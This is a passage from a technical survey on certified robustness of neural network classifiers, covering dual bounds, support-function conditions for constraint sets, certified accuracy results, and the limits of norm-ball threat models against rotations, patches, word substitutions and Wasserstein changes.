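Dvijotham and colleagues allow the input set to be any bounded set over which one can efficiently maximise a linear function. That maximum is σ, so their condition is nearly the same as the one above. The set does not have to be convex or even continuous, and their examples include the spanning trees of a graph.

Dvijotham and colleagues keep the weights free instead of fixing them in one backward pass. Each hidden value has known limits, so every term has a finite minimum whatever the weights are. Finding the best weights is a convex problem, and stopping the search early still gives a valid bound. For ReLU networks, they prove that the best bound equals the optimum of the linear program built from the triangles. In the two-input network, the linear program also gives 0.45 for the ball.

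*Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) explicitly makes the same assumption for convex sets. It groups each ReLU layer with the linear layer after it, which leaves fewer weights to search over. With the same weights, its bound is at least as tight as that of Dvijotham and colleagues, and the two bounds are equal once both searches have finished. The search can also start from weights that reproduce the bound of Wong and Kolter and then improve on it.

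A single backward pass needs only an upper bound on σ. Bunel and colleagues need the point of the set where the maximum occurs, because they use it to decide how to change the weights. Somebody who can bound the conjugate without finding that point can therefore use the single pass, but would need another way to get a search direction for the weights, such as the gradient of the bound.

The most widely used version of the condition is in auto_LiRPA, a software library described in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020). The library derives linear bounds for almost any network written in PyTorch, a standard programming framework. For each output, it finds two linear functions of the input, one that stays below the output throughout the set and one that stays above. It then minimises the lower function over the set and maximises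 the upper one, a step that Xu and colleagues call concretisation. If the lower function is wᵀz + b, its minimum is b − σ(−w), and if the upper one is wᵀz + b, its maximum is b + σ(w). In the notation of the dual bound, w is −ν₁ and b is minus the sum of the H terms.

To use a new constraint set in the auto_LiRPA library, a user must supply a way to bound the conjugate for that set. For ℓp balls, the dual-norm formula gives the bound. Xu and colleagues also wrote a method for synonym substitutions. α,β-CROWN runs on the same library.

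For unusual sets, it matters how the library computes intermediate bounds. Running the full backward pass for every hidden unit takes a lot of computation, so Xu and colleagues recommend a faster method for the intermediate bounds during training, followed by one backward pass for the output. The fastest is interval bound propagation, which carries only a lower and an upper limit for each number through the network and so loses the information that two inputs move together. In the two-input network, the shift and the ball have the same intervals at the input, so interval arithmetic gives h₂ the range −0.7 to 1.7 for both, and the shift's certificate falls back to 0.45. The ℓ2 verifiers that Chiu and colleagues criticised lose tightness in the same way.

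### Tightness and cost

Taken literally, the requirement that the conjugate can be bounded excludes almost no constraint sets in image classification. Every set of images lies inside the box of all possible images, so the conjugate of that box is an upper bound on σ for any constraint set, even one that nobody can describe with a formula.

The full pixel box is also useless, because a certificate over it would prove that the network gives the same answer to every possible picture. No classifier that gives two different answers can have such a certificate, however tight the rest of the method is. The pixel box is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around a mid-grey image, nearly 16 times the usual radius of 8/255 and almost 64 times the smaller one of 2/255. A useful bound has to be close enough to σ to keep the certified margin positive. In the two-input network, adding 0.1 to every value of σ for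 the shift lowers the certified margin from 0.8 to only 0.7, because neither hidden unit changes sign. Larger overestimates also begin to introduce triangle relaxations.

The bound must also be quick to compute, because the method evaluates it so often. The larger of the two plain convolutional networks that Wong and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 62,464 hidden units. Each needs a lower and an upper limit, so a single image requires about 125,000 values of σ before the method computes any margin. With the dual-norm formula, each value takes one pass over a list of 3,072 weights. If a more complicated set required a one-millisecond numerical search for each value, the searches would take about two minutes per image when run one after another. Training repeats this work many times for every image.

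Even for the ℓ∞ ball, the method took too much computation for larger networks. The computation grew with the square of the number of hidden units, because the method had to send a separate example through the dual network for each input number and each ReLU that could switch. Wong and colleagues reduced this by estimating the norm statistically. They multiplied the weights ν₁ by random numbers from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and added up the products. The median absolute value of this sum is exactly ‖ν₁‖₁, so a few dozen lists of random numbers give a good estimate of the norm without writing out all the weights. On MNIST, ten lists were enough to match the test error of exact training. An epoch, one pass through the training data, took less than a minute on one graphics card, while the earlier method had needed hours and gigabytes of memory to train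 the same network.

The estimate can fall below the true norm, which could make a certificate invalid, so Wong and colleagues compute the bound exactly at test time. The estimate also works for only one particular conjugate. An ℓ2 ball needs a different kind of random projection, and a set with a more complicated σ might have no suitable projection.

### Certified accuracy for ℓ∞ from 2018 to 2026

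The results that made this method known are stated as robust error, the share of test images that the classifier gets wrong or cannot certify. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, Wong and colleagues reduced robust error from Wong and Kolter's 5.8% to 3.1%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, they reduced it from 80%, the best figure Dvijotham and colleagues had verified, to 36.4%.

Both new records came from cascades. A cascade is a sequence of networks in which each one handles only the images that the earlier ones could not certify. Cascades were used because the penalty ε‖ν₁‖₁ had the side effect of pushing many weights to exactly zero during training, so the networks used only part of their capacity.

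However, an adversary may be able to change a cascade's answer near an input that one of its networks has certified. Suppose the first network cannot certify x but the second can. The adversary may be able to move x to a nearby input that the first network certifies with a different answer. The cascade will then return that answer, because the second network's certificate is correct but covers only that network's output. Single networks are therefore the safer basis for comparison. The best of them in 2018 had a robust error of 3.67% on MNIST and 46.11% on CIFAR-10 at the same radii.

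*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports some of the best recent results for ReLU networks. The table compares them with the results of the best single networks from Wong and colleagues, with robust error converted to certified accuracy. Accuracy on unaltered images is in brackets.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Wong and colleagues, 2018 | Melis and colleagues, 2026 |
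|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.33% (98.92%) | 98.53% (99.25%) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 56.90% (85.13%) | 93.98% (98.85%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 53.89% (68.28%) | 65.08% (79.21%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 21.78% (28.67%) | 35.84% (53.69%) |

The CIFAR-10 figures from the 2026 competition are close to these. MNIST is nearly solved even at the large radius. Results on CIFAR-10 have improved by 11 to 14 percentage points in eight years, and at 8/255 nearly two thirds of the test images still have no certificate.

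Certification is harder on larger images. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Xu and colleagues certified about 16% of test images in 2020 at a radius of only 1/255, and Melis and colleagues certify 28.19%. On ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes, the figure at the same radius rose from under 9% in 2020 to 14.12% in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*.

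Tighter relaxations alone do not explain the progress. Networks trained on tight linear relaxations have usually had worse results than networks trained on plain intervals, even though intervals give looser bounds. In the two-input network, for example, intervals give a margin of 0.3 − 1.7 + 1 = −0.4 for the ball, which certifies nothing. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work for the explanation that tight relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and hard to optimise. Interval training avoids this problem and produces networks on which bounds stay tight from layer to layer, but used alone it greatly reduces ordinary accuracy.

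Recent methods therefore mix interval bounds with adversarial training. Melis and colleagues first train a teacher network on attacked images. They then train a student network to give attacked images the same class probabilities as the teacher gives the originals, with a second term in the training objective that penalises bad interval bounds. After training, α,β-CROWN computes the certificates using tight relaxations and branch and bound, so it does no harm that the mixed objective is not itself a bound on the worst case.

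The teachers' results show why the interval term is necessary. At radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the teacher classifies 73.55% of the images correctly and withstands AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on 41.99%, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The student classifies only 53.69% correctly, but it withstands AutoAttack on 36.69% and is certified on 35.84%. Because these last two figures differ by less than one percentage point, a better verifier could add very little for a network trained in this way. Most of the remaining loss is the accuracy sacrificed to make the network certifiable.

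ReLU networks may not be the best choice at a radius of 8/255, where SortNet, which has a different architecture, reaches 40.39%. SortNet limits in advance how fast its scores can change with the input, measured in the ℓ∞ norm. Brau and colleagues give the certificate for networks of this kind. If L is the largest possible ratio between a change in the scores and the change in the input, both measured in ℓ∞, then no input change smaller than the margin divided by 2L can alter the answer. Computing the certificate takes one ordinary run of the network and no intermediate bounds. At 2/255, however, SortNet is well behind, at 56.94%.

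Much of this progress depends on the constraint set being a box or a ball. A limit such as L uses only the distance between two inputs, so a uniform brightness shift of 0.6 is treated as the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.6. Interval training likewise replaces any set with the box around it. Ladner and colleagues note that even the competition's specification language, in its first version, could not express properties with linear arithmetic constraints, such as z₁ − z₂ = 0.5, which describes the brightness shift in the two-input network. Version 2.0, released in 2026, was designed to remove such limits, and every benchmark in the main track now has a specification in it.

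## What a norm ball leaves out and what it wrongly includes

A certificate for a box or a ball is useful only if the set contains the changes a classifier should ignore. The usual argument for the norm ball has four premises: small changes do not alter the true class, the set is exactly defined, results are comparable, and the worst case is computable. The premises about definition and comparison hold fairly well, but the one about computation is only partly true. Whether small changes preserve the true class depends on the radius and the image, and many harmless changes are not small in any norm.

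### The case for the ball

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a defence needs a stated limit on the adversary, because without one there may be no experiment that could prove the defence wrong. A norm ball is such a limit, and anyone can check whether an altered image falls within it by subtracting the original and measuring the difference.

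The ball also supplies labels for altered images. To test a classifier on an altered image, we need to know its true class, but people can't label every image in B(x). If no change of size up to ε alters the true class, every image in the ball has the same label as its centre. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this label propagation. They add that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2018 paper.

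Results are comparable as long as the norm and radius stay the same, and they mostly have. *RobustBench* (2020) set up a public leaderboard on this basis, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still describes an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 as the most common choice for CIFAR images.

The worst case is computable in principle, but computing it exactly is usually infeasible for a deep network, and an attack can fail to find it. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later attacks showed to be less robust than their inventors had reported.

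Worst-case analysis is useful even without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but a search for the worst case might find it. This argument works only if the constraint set includes the disturbances the system will face in practice.

### Rotations and shifts

When a 32 × 32 pixel picture with a black left half and a white right half is rotated by one degree about its centre, the edge between the halves moves sideways by about a quarter of a pixel near the top, 14.5 rows above the centre. Image software blends neighbouring pixels to compute the new values, so a black pixel beside the edge goes from 0 to about 0.25. That change is about eight times the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. A rotation of more than about an eighth of a degree is enough to take the picture out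 of the ℓ∞ ball of that radius.

A larger radius does not help. Rotating the picture by four degrees moves the edge by a full pixel and turns the black pixel completely white. An ℓ∞ ball around the original must have a radius of at least 1 to contain the rotated picture, and a ball that large contains every picture.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how much such changes matter. Their adversary could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about 10% of its width and height, or three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 per image, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. They also tested networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

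| Dataset and training | Accuracy on unaltered images | With one random transformation | With the worst of the 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ adversarial | 98.65% | 88.02% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ adversarial | 80.21% | 58.33% | 6.02% |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |

A rotation of 30 degrees is easy to see, but it leaves a digit or a dog recognisable. Even a single random transformation, not chosen by an adversary, lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. Lost corners do not explain the result, because accuracy on the worst transformation was still only 6.55% when Engstrom and colleagues put a black border around the CIFAR-10 images so that nothing fell outside the frame.

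ℓ∞ training gave almost no protection, and on MNIST it made matters worse. Against shifts alone, the standard MNIST network kept an accuracy of 89.80% and the ℓ∞-trained one only 34.13%. When the adversary could use both kinds of change, the losses roughly added up. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are largely orthogonal, meaning that progress on one brings little progress on the other.

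The usual gradient attack also works badly here. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps left an accuracy of 62.69%, while taking the worst of ten random transformations left 20.13%. The network's error rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so gradient search gets stuck. Even testing the full grid doesn't establish how the network behaves at the angles between grid points, which a certificate for rotations would have to cover.

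### Printed glasses

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, fooled face-recognition networks with coloured spectacle frames. The frames covered about 6.5% of the pixels in the face image, but the colours within that area could change by any amount, so a small ℓ∞ ball around the original image does not contain the altered one.

Sharif and colleagues used an optimiser to choose the colours of the eyeglass frames. It used a set of photographs of the wearer so that the same frames would work in different poses, and it moved the frames slightly at each step to allow for imperfect fit. Extra terms in the objective favoured smooth patterns and printable colours. The researchers then printed the frames on glossy paper, for about $0.22 a pair, and fixed them to real glasses.

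Three of the researchers wore the frames to test them against two networks, one that recognised ten people and another that recognised 143. They avoided recognition in 80% to 100% of the photographs, though one researcher needed larger frames against one network. When they tried to impersonate a specific person, four of the six attempts worked in at least 87% of the photographs and two in only about 16%. The photographs were taken indoors under steady lighting, at a fixed distance from the camera, so the success rates may not hold outdoors.

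The same experiments included an attack much closer to what a norm ball describes, with tiny changes spread across the whole face. It succeeded every time when applied digitally, with an average change of 1.7 brightness steps out of 255. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 steps, enough to obscure changes that small, so the attack was impractical for anyone who had to work through a camera.

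### Changes inside the ball that alter the true class

A certificate proves that the classifier's prediction is constant throughout B(x). If the ball also contains an image that people would put in another class, the certificate proves that the classifier mislabels that image. Researchers call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example, because the classifier's prediction stays the same even though the true class has changed. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that classifiers trained for ℓp robustness were more vulnerable to these examples than undefended ones.

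In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this on MNIST with human judges. For each of 100 random test digits, a program looked for the training digit of another class that was closest after small rotations and shifts, and used it to guide changes to the test digit within the ball. One researcher also altered digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the results. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

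At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of the digits and the human editor on 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. The jump makes sense because at 0.4 black background can rise to 0.4 and white ink can fall to 0.6, so a new stroke can be almost as bright as what remains of an old one.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the program's 100 images, which is broadly consistent with the certificate, but it agreed with the human judges on only 63%. On the handmade images, it agreed with them on 12%. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct; the fault is in the constraint set.

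The network of Melis and colleagues, one of the best on MNIST, has a certified accuracy of 93.98% at radius 0.3. If the program's 21% is typical of the test set, then at least 15% of the test images have a certificate that guarantees a wrong answer somewhere in the ball. The 15% is rough because the 21% comes from a sample of only 100 digits. Still, past a certain point, higher certified accuracy at this radius is a sign of a worse classifier.

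Networks can reach such scores because MNIST digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which should be a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8. In MNIST it is a fairly good clue, and changes of 0.4 per pixel hardly affect the count. A network that relies on such clues does well on the test set without using the strokes that people look at. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but networks trained against large ℓ∞ changes still matched people's labels less often than an undefended network did.

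Smaller balls are less likely to include images whose true class has changed. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) accepts that an ℓ∞ limit of about 0.1 rules out a change of class in images that are essentially black and white, which covers the smaller of the two standard MNIST radii. For colour photographs, Tramèr and colleagues collect examples from other work. A change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower-curtain print, 25/255 can reliably fool people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and 32/255 can turn one CIFAR-10 class into another. All of these are at least twice the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. Wrong inclusion has therefore been demonstrated for the large MNIST balls, but for photographs it is so far mostly a reason to avoid balls larger than the usual ones.

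### One radius for every image

Let ε∗(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives an image x a different true class. It varies from image to image. For example, replacing a bird that fills the frame takes a larger ℓ2 change than replacing one that occupies a few pixels. If the whole dataset shares a single radius ε, the norm ball wrongly includes changes that alter the true class wherever ε is larger than ε∗(x). To avoid this for every image, ε must stay below the smallest ε∗(x) in the dataset, which gives most images a weaker guarantee than they could have had.

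The dual bound can use a different ε for each image without extra computation, because ε enters the formula as a number. The obstacle is finding ε∗(x), which depends on human judgement and can't be calculated from a formula.

Even with the right radius for each image, a norm ball limits only the size of a change, regardless of its direction. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a rose hip with four changes of the same ℓ∞ size, 240/255. Random noise, motion blur and altered colour saturation leave it a rose hip, but the fourth change turns it into something else. Any ℓ∞ ball around the original photograph that includes the blurred version therefore also includes the version that changes class.

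One alternative to a norm ball measures how far a change moves an image x towards another class. It takes the directions from x to training images with other labels, divides the distance the change covers in each direction by the distance at which the class would switch, and keeps the largest result. The changes that score below a given threshold form a convex set, which can include heavy blur and still exclude a much smaller step towards another class. But the set depends on which training images are available.

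A perfect distance measure would place every image of the same class closer to x than any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as solving the classification problem itself, since anyone who had it could classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

### Whether real attackers stay inside a ball

Gilmer and colleagues raise a different objection that would hold even if the ball matched human perception exactly. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling case. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers tolerate the changes. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign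 can knock the sign over.

They apply the same test to the printed glasses. If a guard stands at the checkpoint, the attacker would do better with a prosthetic disguise that fools both the guard and the network. If nobody is watching, the glasses don't need to be discreet. So the glasses show that effective attacks exist outside the ball, but they are weak evidence about which attacks people would choose.

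An attacker who is free to choose the starting image can submit unaltered photographs until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Defences that lower accuracy on unaltered images make it easier, and certified networks lose a lot of that accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Melis and colleagues with the 8/255 certificates misclassifies 46% of unaltered test images, so an attacker would need about two tries on average.

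Goodfellow disagreed with part of this in the paper itself. In his view, security depends on whether errors are easy to find and repeat, and the share of possible inputs that produce an error is mostly irrelevant. The right balance between ordinary and adversarial accuracy then depends on how often an attacker is present. In one comparison in the paper, a defended network was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

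The main defense of the norm ball is that it is a test that a robust classifier must pass. Carlini and colleagues concede that the ℓp adversary is highly limited and does not match real threats, but they think a classifier that fails against it will almost certainly fail against realistic adversaries too. *RobustBench* likewise calls robustness to small ℓp changes "necessary but not sufficient".

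This reply is right when the ball is small and the adversary's constraint set contains it, as it does for an attacker with full control of the pixels. Any failure in the ball is then also a failure in the larger set. The reply is wrong for an adversary who can only rotate the image, because the failure may be at a point that no rotation reaches. It is also wrong when the ball is too large. At radius 0.4 on MNIST, a classifier that agreed with people on every image would fail the test for most digits, because the ball around each of those digits contains images that people would label differently.

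### Transfer to other kinds of change

Any benefit outside the certified set must come from training, and only experiments can show it. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood every ℓ∞ attack at its radius of 0.3. When they changed only background pixels, by any amount, and left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone, accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle also caused misclassification, after a median of six tries.

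*CTBENCH* (2024) compared networks with certified training to standard and adversarially trained networks on MNIST-C, a set of 15 corruptions that preserve the digit. None of the networks had seen the corruptions in training. Based on the results, the paper hypothesized that some corruptions are at odds with adversarial robustness, and the CIFAR-10 results were consistent with this. These tests measure average accuracy on fixed corruptions, which is easier to achieve than robustness to an adversary who picks the worst one.

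Progress against norm-bounded attacks has also slowed. Muthukumar and colleagues observe that robust accuracies on the *RobustBench* leaderboard have levelled off in recent years. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still calls the best defence against these attacks an open question, and it uses separate models of variation for visible changes such as lighting and weather. These models would be less necessary if robustness to norm-bounded attacks carried over to such changes.

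### The open question in 2018

Wong and Kolter recognised this problem when they developed the dual bound. They close their paper with two remaining tasks, making the method scale and going beyond "simple norm bounds", and cite both the printed glasses and the rotations. They expect much work to remain on deciding which changes we want classifiers to resist and on handling the resulting sets of inputs, which they think are likely to be "highly non-convex". A few months later, Wong and colleagues had made the method scale much better, and they named the choice of perturbations a network "should" resist as one of the major challenges ahead.

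Their own condition on the conjugate already answers part of the question of method, but it gives no help in choosing the set.

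## Other sets whose conjugate can be computed or bounded

Some sets other than norm balls also have convenient conjugates. A few rules turn known conjugates into new ones, so anyone certifying against an unusual adversary can often use them to derive σ.

### Rules for combining sets

The symbol σ_B denotes the conjugate of a set B. Ben-Tal and colleagues use nearly all of the following rules in robust optimisation, and the rules hold unchanged for certificates.

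| New set | Its conjugate at ν |
|---|---|
| Shift: every z in B, plus a fixed list a | σ_B(ν) + νᵀa |
| Scaling: every z in B, times t ≥ 0 | t·σ_B(ν) |
| Linear image: Az for every z in B | σ_B(Aᵀν) |
| Sum: y + z for every y in B and z in C | σ_B(ν) + σ_C(ν) |
| Product: y from B and z from C, written one after the other | σ_B(first part of ν) + σ_C(second part of ν) |
| Union of B and C | the larger of σ_B(ν) and σ_C(ν) |
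| Intersection of B and C | the smallest σ_B(u) + σ_C(ν − u) over all u |

The sum rule holds because the adversary chooses y and z independently and can maximise each term separately. For a union, the best point lies in one of the two pieces. The intersection rule, which tightened the bound for the clipped ℓ2 ball, is exact for closed convex sets whose interiors overlap.

The brightness shift in the two-input network is a linear image of the interval from −0.6 to 0.6. The matrix A is a column of ones, which maps a number t to the pair (t, t), so Aᵀν is the sum of the entries of ν. The conjugate for the interval is 0.6 times the absolute value, so the conjugate for the shift is 0.6|ν₁ + ν₂|.

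Suppose the camera also adds noise of up to 0.05 to each input separately. By the sum rule,

σ(ν) = νᵀx + 0.6·|sum of the entries of ν| + 0.05·‖ν‖₁.

The hidden value h₂ now ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, so it still never changes sign, and the certified margin of 0.7 is exact. The smallest ℓ∞ ball that contains the same inputs has radius 0.65. The true smallest margin over that ball is also 0.7, but the method certifies only 0.3.

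### Boxes, ellipsoids and polytopes

| Set | σ(ν) | Work for each ν |
|---|---|---|
| Box: each number may move by up to r_i from x_i | νᵀx + sum over i of r_i·\|ν_i\| | one pass over the weights |
| Ellipsoid: x + Aζ, with ‖ζ‖₂ ≤ ρ | νᵀx + ρ‖Aᵀν‖₂ | one multiplication by a matrix |
| Polytope with corners v₁, …, v_K | the largest νᵀv_k | K passes |
| Polytope of all z with Gz ≤ g | the smallest gᵀλ over λ ≥ 0 with Gᵀλ = ν | a linear program |

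An ellipsoid is a linear image of an ℓ2 ball. An ℓ2 ball limits changes equally in every direction, but an ellipsoid can be long in some directions and thin in others, so it can allow a large change in overall brightness and only small changes to individual pixels.

A polytope is a bounded set with flat sides. The last row of the table comes from linear-programming duality. If λ ≥ 0 and Gᵀλ = ν, then νᵀz = λᵀGz ≤ λᵀg for every z in the set, so any such λ gives a valid upper bound, even if a solver stops before finding the best one. Ben-Tal and colleagues derive similar minimisation formulas for sets that have curved sides and are defined by convex inequalities.

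A polytope's list of sides and its list of corners can differ enormously in length. For a CIFAR-10 image, a box has 6,144 sides and 2³⁰⁷² corners, and an ℓ1 ball has the reverse. Both have short formulas, so neither needs a long list in practice, but an unfamiliar polytope may be easy to handle in one description and intractable in the other.

### A patch anywhere in the image

A sticker on a road sign completely changes a small part of the image and leaves the rest unchanged. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni et al., 2020) models this with an adversary who can place a square patch anywhere in the image and set the pixels under it to any values between 0 and 1.

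If we know the position of the patch, the constraint set is a box. Pixels under the patch have the whole range and the others have none. With an unknown position, the set is the union of these boxes, so we take the maximum:

σ(ν) = νᵀx + max over positions of [ sum over values under the patch of |ν_i|·r_i ].

Here r_i is again how far coordinate i can move in the direction that raises νᵀz. A p × p patch has (m − p + 1)² positions in an m × m image, or 784 for a 5 × 5 patch on CIFAR-10. Running totals along the rows and columns give all 784 sums in time proportional to the number of pixels.

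The exact conjugate takes little compute, but interval bound propagation cannot use it at the input. The method replaces the union with the smallest box containing it, and since a patch can cover any pixel, that box is the set of all possible images. Chiang and colleagues therefore propagate intervals separately for each patch position and certify the image only if the smallest resulting margin is positive. This is sound because certifying every set in a union certifies the whole union.

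Separate runs also give tighter ranges in the hidden layers. Chiang and colleagues tried merging the intervals of neighbouring positions, in blocks of 4 × 4, after the first layer. On MNIST with 5 × 5 patches, this cut the training time of a small network from 16.3 to 10.2 hours, but certified accuracy fell from 59.7% to 38.3%. Training on a few positions per image and checking all of them only at test time worked better. Their largest network would have taken almost 15 days to train on every position, but it took less than a day with sampled positions. It certified 51.9% of CIFAR-10 images against 2 × 2 patches and 30.3% against 5 × 5 patches, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 65.8% and 47.8%, respectively.

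These figures are low for a patch that covers 2.4% of the picture, but defences without a proof did worse. One of them smooths regions where pixel values change sharply. ImageNet classifiers with this defence kept 78% accuracy against 42 × 42 patches when the attack ignored the smoothing, but only 14% when Chiang and colleagues included the smoothing in the attack.

A proof for square patches also holds for any shape that fits inside the square. For other shapes, only the set of pixels that count as covered has to change. Chiang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against square patches and certified it against 25-pixel lines, diamonds and parallelograms, with certified accuracy between 29.0% and 30.7%. The printed spectacle frames are also a region of arbitrary colour, but they are much larger, and a photograph of somebody wearing them also differs from the original in pose and lighting.

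The box for each position is exact, so the losses must come from the intervals in later layers and from training. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) introduced a different defence, BagCert, against the same adversary. BagCert certified 60% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images against 5 × 5 patches in 43 seconds, with 86% accuracy on unaltered images.

### Replacing a limited number of words

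A network that classifies sentences represents each word by a list of numbers, its embedding. Xu and colleagues consider an adversary who may replace at most δ words of a sentence, each with a synonym from a fixed list. The input z is the concatenated embeddings, so a linear function of z is a sum with one term per word.

Without the limit δ, this would be a product of small finite sets, and the worst case would simply take the worst synonym at every position. To respect the limit, Xu and colleagues use dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems. Let g(i, j) be the smallest value of the constant plus the contributions of the first i words when exactly j of them are replacements. Then g(i, j) is the smaller of

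- g(i − 1, j) plus the contribution of word i as written, and
- g(i − 1, j − 1) plus the lowest contribution of any synonym of word i.

The lower bound for the sentence is the smallest g(n, j) with j no larger than δ.

For example, suppose the review is "truly great film" and a linear lower bound on the margin has constant −0.4. The three words contribute 0.4, 1.5 and 0.1 as written, while their worst synonyms contribute 0.1, 0.3 and −0.1.

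| After the word | None replaced | One replaced | Two replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| (constant only) | −0.4 | | |
| truly | 0.0 | −0.3 | |
| great | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| film | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The entry for one replacement after "great" is the smaller of −0.3 + 1.5 = 1.2, if the adversary replaces "truly", and 0.0 + 0.3 = 0.3, if the adversary replaces "great". With δ = 2, the smallest number in the last row is 0.1, so the certificate holds. If the adversary replaced all three words, the total would be −0.1 and the certificate would fail.

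Each replacement here lowers the total by a fixed amount (0.3, 1.2 or 0.2), so one could also sort these amounts and subtract the δ largest. Sorting also works for an adversary who changes a few pixels. Unlike sorting, the table can handle rules that link neighbouring words, such as a ban on replacing two in a row.

The dynamic programme finds the exact minimum of a linear function, but bounding the hidden layers can still lose the benefit of limiting how many words the adversary may replace. Xu and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, on SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews. It classified 82.0% of test sentences correctly. Linear bounds throughout the network certified 65.0% of them against one word replacement, 51.2% against two and 38.7% against six. Plain intervals certified 0.6% for every limit from one to six. This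 figure does not change because each word's interval has to cover all its synonyms, whatever the limit.

After training with bounds that combine intervals and one backward pass, the transformer was certified on about 77.4% of sentences for every limit from one to six replacements, and its ordinary accuracy was 78.5%. Limiting the number of replacements made almost no difference for this network, but it matters much more for networks not trained for certification.

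### Insertions and deletions

Sentences of different lengths are represented by vectors of different lengths, so no single weight vector ν applies to all of them. This makes νᵀz undefined on part of the constraint set, so the conjugate is undefined too. Padding every sentence with blanks to a common length would fix this, but inserting one word near the beginning moves every later word along by one position, so the range at each of those positions must also include the preceding word. The bounds would be much looser than for a single substitution.

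Certificates for such edits use a distance between whole texts. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) uses every sentence within k character edits of the original as its constraint set and requires a positive margin on all of them.

*CERT-ED* (2024) proves a certificate over the same kind of ball for a smoothed classifier. Its bound depends on the edited text only through the numbers of deletions, insertions and substitutions. For r edits, the bound is lowest when all r are substitutions, so checking that case is enough. The proof uses no linear function of the input and needs no conjugate.

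### Moving pixel mass

The ℓp norms don't depend on where pixels are. If a white dot on a black background moves by one pixel, the ℓ∞ distance is 1, the same as if it had moved across the picture. The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, measures the least work needed to turn one image into the other by moving brightness between pixels. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) proposed it as a limit on the adversary. A radius of 0.1 allows the adversary to move 10% of the image's total brightness by one pixel, or 5% by two pixels.

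Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, write the set in terms of a transport plan. Let Π_ij ≥ 0 be the amount of brightness that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and C_ij the distance between the two pixels. The amounts that leave pixel i and the amount that stays there add up to its original value x_i, and the amounts that end up at pixel j add up to its new value z_j. The sum of all Π_ij·C_ij may be at most δ, which is ε times the total brightness of x.

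All these conditions are linear, so the plans form a polytope and the images are a linear image of it. The conjugate is the largest sum of Π_ij·ν_j over all permitted plans. That is a linear program with n² unknowns, but its dual, which Wu and colleagues derive for one step of an attack, has only one:

σ(ν) = min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λδ + sum over i of x_i · max over j of (ν_j − λC_ij) ].

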